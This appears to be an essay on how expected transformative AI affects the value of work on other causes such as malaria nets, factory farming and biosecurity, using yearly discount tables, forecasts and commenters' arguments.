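The optimistic argument is that superintelligent AI, if it does what people want, will eradicate malaria and end factory farming better than any human could. Clatterbuck and her co-author reply that saving lives for five years is worthwhile even if AI takes over in the sixth. They also ask how AI would do it, since after someone invents a treatment, others have to make it reliable, manufacture it, get it approved and pay for it. Good drugs for HIV already exist, for example, but American political decisions have cut much of the money and staff for delivering them.

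They suggest asking whether a problem needs progress in technology, economics, politics and culture, and whether AI would also help the people who oppose a solution. Nobody will use AI to defend malaria, but meat producers can use it as easily as campaigners against factory farming can. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of solving the technical part of a problem, 80% for the economic part, and 50% each for the political and cultural parts. If these chances are independent, AI has only a 19% chance of solving the whole problem, but they may not be. A much cheaper substitute for meat would probably change people's habits and weaken the farm lobby, which could raise the overall chance to as much as 50%.

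The pessimistic argument for dismissing other work is that none of it will matter if AI kills everyone. Nuclear war would also make almost all other work pointless, yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing it. Clatterbuck and her co-author cite Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which were 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI. This difference could justify far more work on AI, but a 10% chance of catastrophe leaves at least 90% of the value of other work intact. To dismiss other work entirely, someone would have to be nearly certain of disaster and also think people could still prevent it. If people couldn't prevent it, the best thing left to do would be to help those who are suffering now.

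The third argument is that AI will change so much that present plans will be useless, so people should build up resources and wait. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence*, MacAskill has argued that large donors should invest now and give the money away once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A commenter on that article replied that some preparations, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions, take a long time and should be made well before AGI, because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher close to it. Waiting also suits money better than careers, because an investment can grow over five years while a campaigner who stops work for that long loses skills and contacts.

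Clatterbuck and her co-author add that if nobody knows whether AI will help or hinder a project, the possibilities may cancel out, leaving today's plan as the best guess. This is their weakest reply, because there are often specific reasons to expect AI to do both. For example, it could make meat grown from cells much cheaper, but it could also make factory farms more profitable. As Greaves argued about complex cluelessness, such effects need not cancel out.

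They also point out that the three arguments count against work on AI too. If AI can solve malaria, perhaps it can solve alignment, and upheaval could make today's AI policies obsolete. That is a fair point, but AI risk work has to help before or during the arrival of transformative AI, so it loses less than most work does if it becomes useless afterwards.

### How much value a project loses

Anima International, an animal charity, asked two people who mostly think about AI how it should adapt. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, recommended heavily discounting benefits that arrive late, and gave 10% a year as a simple model. Suppose, then, that each year carries a 10% chance that AI ends whatever benefits a project has left. Counting survival to each year's end, a project with three equal years of benefit keeps

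(0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) / 3 = 81%

of its value. A project with twenty equal years keeps about 40%. The table shows how the result changes with the yearly probability.

| Chance each year that AI ends the benefits | Three years of benefit | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 90% | 81% |
| 5% | 90% | 76% | 61% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 40% |
| 20% | 65% | 36% | 20% |
| 30% | 51% | 23% | 12% |

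Different forecasts correspond to different rows. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast implies roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, or a little under 2% a year. The Metaculus median of late 2032 implies about 11% a year. Both figures are for the arrival of AGI, and the benefits of most projects would not end on that day, so the right row for a given project may be one with a lower rate.

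A project also loses value if it takes time to start helping. At the 10% rate, a law that helps animals for fifteen years keeps 48% of its value if it takes effect at once, but 28% if it takes five years to pass. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Lizka and West's review, did a similar calculation for the Shrimp Welfare Project, which supplies machines that stun shrimp before slaughter. He estimated that a donation takes about 1.6 years to produce a working machine. A machine that would have brought forward ten years of benefit therefore keeps 84% of its value if only effects within the next ten years count, and 34% if only effects within the next five years count.

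These figures can change which project is best within a cause. In an example from *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, the best fast projects do five times as much good in their first year as slow ones, but only a quarter as much over the long run. Suppose a fast project produces 5 units of good in one year and a slow one produces 1 unit a year for twenty years. At the 10% rate, the slow project is better, by 7.9 units to 4.5. At 20%, both produce about 4 units. Someone who expects AI sooner than that should prefer the fast project, but has no new reason to leave the field.

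### Nets last three years, but lives last longer

One reader was surprised that Clatterbuck's analysis did not mention bed nets, which wear out after about three years. The reader thought AI should not affect anyone's willingness to fund nets unless it transforms the world within about four years. An employee of the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets, similarly writes in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* that AGI timelines don't matter to the daily work of making distributions more efficient.

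This is right if AI ends malaria. A net would protect children until then, and the children it saved could grow up in a much richer world. But if AI kills everyone, those children die too. Suppose a saved child would otherwise live another 60 years. A 1% annual chance of extinction reduces that to about 45 years in expectation, and a 10% chance reduces it to nine. Extinction risk therefore weakens the case for nets more than the short life of a net suggests. However, a 10% annual chance means a 65% chance of extinction within a decade, far higher than most forecasters expect.

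Some people think the prospect of transformative AI is a reason to help sooner. ScienceMon (2025), in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, describes being a biologist who has pledged to donate but has no technical skills for AI safety. If superintelligence goes horribly, ScienceMon won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help as badly. Both possibilities favour giving to global health now.

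The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has partly accepted this reasoning. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026) explained that a secondary reason for spending faster was that safe transformative AI could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for health donations later. The main reason was that the funder expected much more money from its own donors and others in the coming years.

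The reasoning is less favourable to someone choosing a career that requires long training. If a student trains for ten years and then does thirty equally useful years of health work, that work keeps only about 10% of its value at the 10% rate, but about 61% at the 2% rate. A nurse or logistics manager who can start this year loses much less.

### Would factory farming survive?

A commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* noticed that effective altruists who don't focus on animals tend to accept that transformative AI will end factory farming, with something like Matt Reardon's 99% certainty, while most who do focus on animals doubt it. Agreement within either group isn't strong evidence, because an animal advocate who became convinced that AI would end factory farming would have a good reason to leave the field.

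Lewis Bollard, who runs grantmaking for farm animals at Coefficient Giving, is one of the doubters. In Patel's interview *Lewis Bollard*, he called the end of factory farming "far from inevitable" and said the number of animals in factory farms grows by about 2% a year. At that rate there would be 22% more in ten years.

Bollard tested Lizka and West's advice on McDonald's promise to use only cage-free eggs. He listed six possible worlds in 2050. The promise would be irrelevant if no physical humans remained, if people ate entirely different food, or if a radically changed society no longer wanted McDonald's. It could still matter if McDonald's survived the upheaval, if AI turned out to be about as important as the internet, or if AGI never arrived. He did not think the first three worlds were obviously more likely than the others.

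Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and animals, gave the first scenario a 65% chance, mostly because he thought everyone would be dead, and gave 15% each to different food and no AGI. By his figures, the promise has little more than a 15% chance of mattering in 2050. West thought the promise might lapse even if McDonald's survived, because companies already use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon such promises.

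This affects estimates of how much campaigns achieve. An analysis of Anima International's work in Poland assumed that companies' promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Lizka and West's rough alternative was nine years. If benefits are proportional to that time, the shorter estimate cuts a campaign's value by about three-quarters, so a campaign that looked four times as good as the next best option would now look about equally good.

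Clatterbuck and her co-author expect that technology alone won't be enough. Many people have been reluctant to eat meat substitutes, and large companies will use AI to defend the money they have at stake. When a commenter argued that an AI-driven economy could build factories for cultivated meat within a couple of years, Clatterbuck agreed that production capacity was not a significant obstacle. She worried more that law and custom would stop people from switching, although she thought very low prices might change customs quickly.

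Dickens (2026), in *The future will be weirder than that*, rejects this view. He sees only two plausible futures, one in which AI progress slows and one in which superintelligence changes almost everything. In the second, AI would be better than people at lobbying and campaigning as well as at science, so there is no reason to expect today's farm lobby or laws to have any force. He later explained that he was criticising plans that assume AI will revolutionise food technology but leave food regulation as it is. He was not arguing against traditional animal advocacy, which makes sense for people who expect slow progress or find AI too unpredictable to plan for.

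The main dispute is over how long such a middle period would last. Suppose AI makes cultivated meat cheap in 2030 but doesn't transform government until 2035. Somebody who had persuaded a legislature to allow its sale would have achieved up to five years of large benefits, but would have achieved nothing if both changes came in the same year. Michael St Jules, another commenter on Lizka and West, thought most people's tastes and values would change little in ten years, because societies mainly change their values as new generations replace old ones. That is a reason to expect some middle period, at least if people remain in charge, though a campaign that improves conditions on farms next year would do good even without one.

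Some laws might keep farms going after people stop wanting their products. Lizka and West gave the example of the US Department of Agriculture, which buys surplus farm produce and so guarantees farmers some revenue whatever the demand. They thought preventing such laws from becoming permanent could be very valuable, but knew of no project ready for funding. They also expected wild animals to outnumber farmed ones in most worlds transformed by AI, which makes farm campaigns a poor way to affect the distant future, though they may still be worthwhile for helping animals this decade.

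### Controls on biological materials

AI could make some other work more valuable. Clatterbuck gives the example of making it harder to buy the ingredients of biological weapons. She considers this a good bet today but not a great one, because lack of knowledge is the main barrier for would-be attackers. If AI supplied that knowledge, getting the ingredients would become the main barrier.

Suppose 100 people want to release a dangerous pathogen, two of them know how to make one, and half of those who know how could get the materials. Controls that halved access to the materials would cut the expected number of capable attackers from one to 0.5. If AI raised the number of people with the knowledge to 20, the same controls would cut the expected number from ten to five, making them ten times as valuable. The gain would be smaller if AI also helped attackers get round the controls.

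If transformative AI arrives early, there is also less time for a pandemic to happen first. If an engineered pandemic that threatened civilisation had a 0.2% chance of occurring each year, the total risk would be 7.7% over 40 years but only 2% over ten. If AI brought defences that ended the danger after ten years, it would have to make each of those years about four times as risky to bring the total back to 7.7%. Biosecurity work becomes more important overall only if AI raises the yearly danger by a larger factor than it shortens the period of danger.

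The type of work matters too. In a comment on Häberli's *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (2025), Denkenberger expected AI to make engineered pandemics and nuclear conflict more likely. He suggested moving away from slow projects, such as getting germicidal ultraviolet light into widespread use, and towards early warning systems and rapid response plans. Controls on materials could fit his advice if governments adopt them soon, but at the 10% annual rate, a control that takes ten years to negotiate has a 35% chance of arriving in time.

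### Undercut or outweighed

A commenter on Clatterbuck's analysis agreed that much other work was about as valuable as before, but thought this was basically irrelevant. AI undercuts a project if it reduces the good the project does, whereas AI work outweighs a project if it does more good, even if the project does as much good as ever. The commenter found it very plausible that AI work almost always outweighs other work, and saw no strong reason in the analysis to disbelieve it.

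Clatterbuck accepted that her question would be unimportant if AI work never undercut other projects but always outweighed them. She doubted this was generally true, and suggested that some large projects on factory farming or climate change might do enough good to compete. But she and her co-author did not compare the cost-effectiveness of different causes, because that was too big a task for one article. Their analysis can therefore show that malaria work still saves lives in a world with advanced AI, but not whether a particular person would do more good by leaving that work.

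Undercutting rarely decides that choice. At the 10% rate, a twenty-year project loses about 60% of its value. If AI work was already a hundred times as good as the project, this discount makes it about 250 times as good, but it was the better choice anyway. If the project was three times as good as AI work, it is still slightly better. Assuming the AI work itself loses no value, the discount changes the answer only for twenty-year projects that started out between one and two and a half times as good as AI work. For three-year projects, the upper limit is 1.2 times. So most of the case for switching has to come from the higher marginal value of AI work.

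Another commenter proposed, as a compromise, that AI reduces the expected value of other causes by perhaps 50% to 90%. Clatterbuck did not want to replace one general rule with another, because AI can also make a problem worse and so make work on it more valuable. The survival table supports her position, since at 10% a year a twenty-year project falls inside the commenter's range but a three-year project falls well outside it.

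A third commenter worried that analyses like this encourage people to ask whether their current work is useless, when they should ask whether they could do substantially more good elsewhere. Someone who asks only the first question will probably make a few adjustments and stay in the same work. Clatterbuck acknowledged the risk.

### Planning for AI without switching to it

Häberli had proposed a middle position six months earlier. He thought the movement was dividing into people who worked on AI safety because they expected transformative AI, and people who worked on other causes as if it were not coming. He wanted people in every cause to plan for AI reshaping the world within 10 to 15 years, without all of them working on AI safety. He also thought that current health and animal projects were unlikely to be the best use of resources if they would not hold up in such a future. That is too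 strict as a general rule, because bed nets provide most of their benefit before such a change, so it hardly matters whether the programme would survive it.

Patrick Hoang, a first-year student who replied to him, gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040 and did not want to abandon his degree for a field he had little chance of entering soon. He suggested a contingency plan for switching quickly to AI safety if, for example, a government declares an emergency or even conservative superforecasters expect AGI before 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for 2026, those forecasters don't yet expect it by then. Making such a plan takes little effort, but a student who waits for one of these signals may have no time left to train.

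The clearest example of Häberli's approach in 2026 is Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which offered $10 million to $30 million for work on health and prosperity in a world transformed by AI. In one of its scenarios, AI compresses decades of medical research into a few years, and the remaining obstacles are clinical trials, approval and delivery to poor people. In another, AI takes over the call-centre and software work that poorer countries had relied on for growth, and their governments lose tax revenue that pays for health care. Suitable projects included building capacity for clinical trials in poorer countries and helping them redesign their taxes. Coefficient Giving excluded projects that only use AI as a tool, such as AI tutoring, because it funds those separately. Even $30 million is only 3% of what it committed to GiveWell's recommendations for the year, so planning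 for AI is still a small part of its health work.

Animal advocates have mostly produced ideas so far. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI* suggested that the whole movement adopt the goal of aligning advanced AI and the people who control it with animals' interests by 2030. The project behind *Input needed AI animal advocacy* asked volunteers to test strategies against several AGI scenarios and planned to turn the most promising into pilot programmes by mid-2026, but no results seem to be public yet. Dickens also quotes a new fund that offers to pay for AI training for charity staff and for research on how AI might make it possible to farm new species, such as octopuses. He thought such projects would be useful only for a limited time, because AI literacy will be irrelevant once AI surpasses human workers. The training could still be worthwhile, since a two-day course can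 repay its cost within months.

In August, a grantmaker for alternatives to meat criticised his colleagues' preparations for AI in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026). He thought they were preparing well for the large donations they hoped for after Anthropic sells shares to the public, but doing much less about the possibility that AI would change the problems they work on. He compared this with the 2024 American election. Donors to health and climate causes knew that Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning, but most were still unprepared when his administration cut foreign aid and climate spending.

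Conrad wanted grantmakers to look for whatever would hold a field back if research became much faster. In his own field, he thought this favoured work on policy and regulation, the kind of plan Dickens criticises. He also recommended that grantmakers follow AI closely enough to recognise an emergency and switch to AI policy if one came.

One reader found it strange that someone could expect AGI so soon and not reconsider being a grantmaker in another field. Conrad replied that he had been thinking about it for months and that others should too. He expected most to stay, partly because they have a comparative advantage in the fields they know, while AI funders would do better to hire someone with years of experience at an AI non-profit. He added that this might still be a form of denial. His argument is sound if AI funders can find enough experienced people, but by Zurek's count only 30 to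 60 people in the world do that job.
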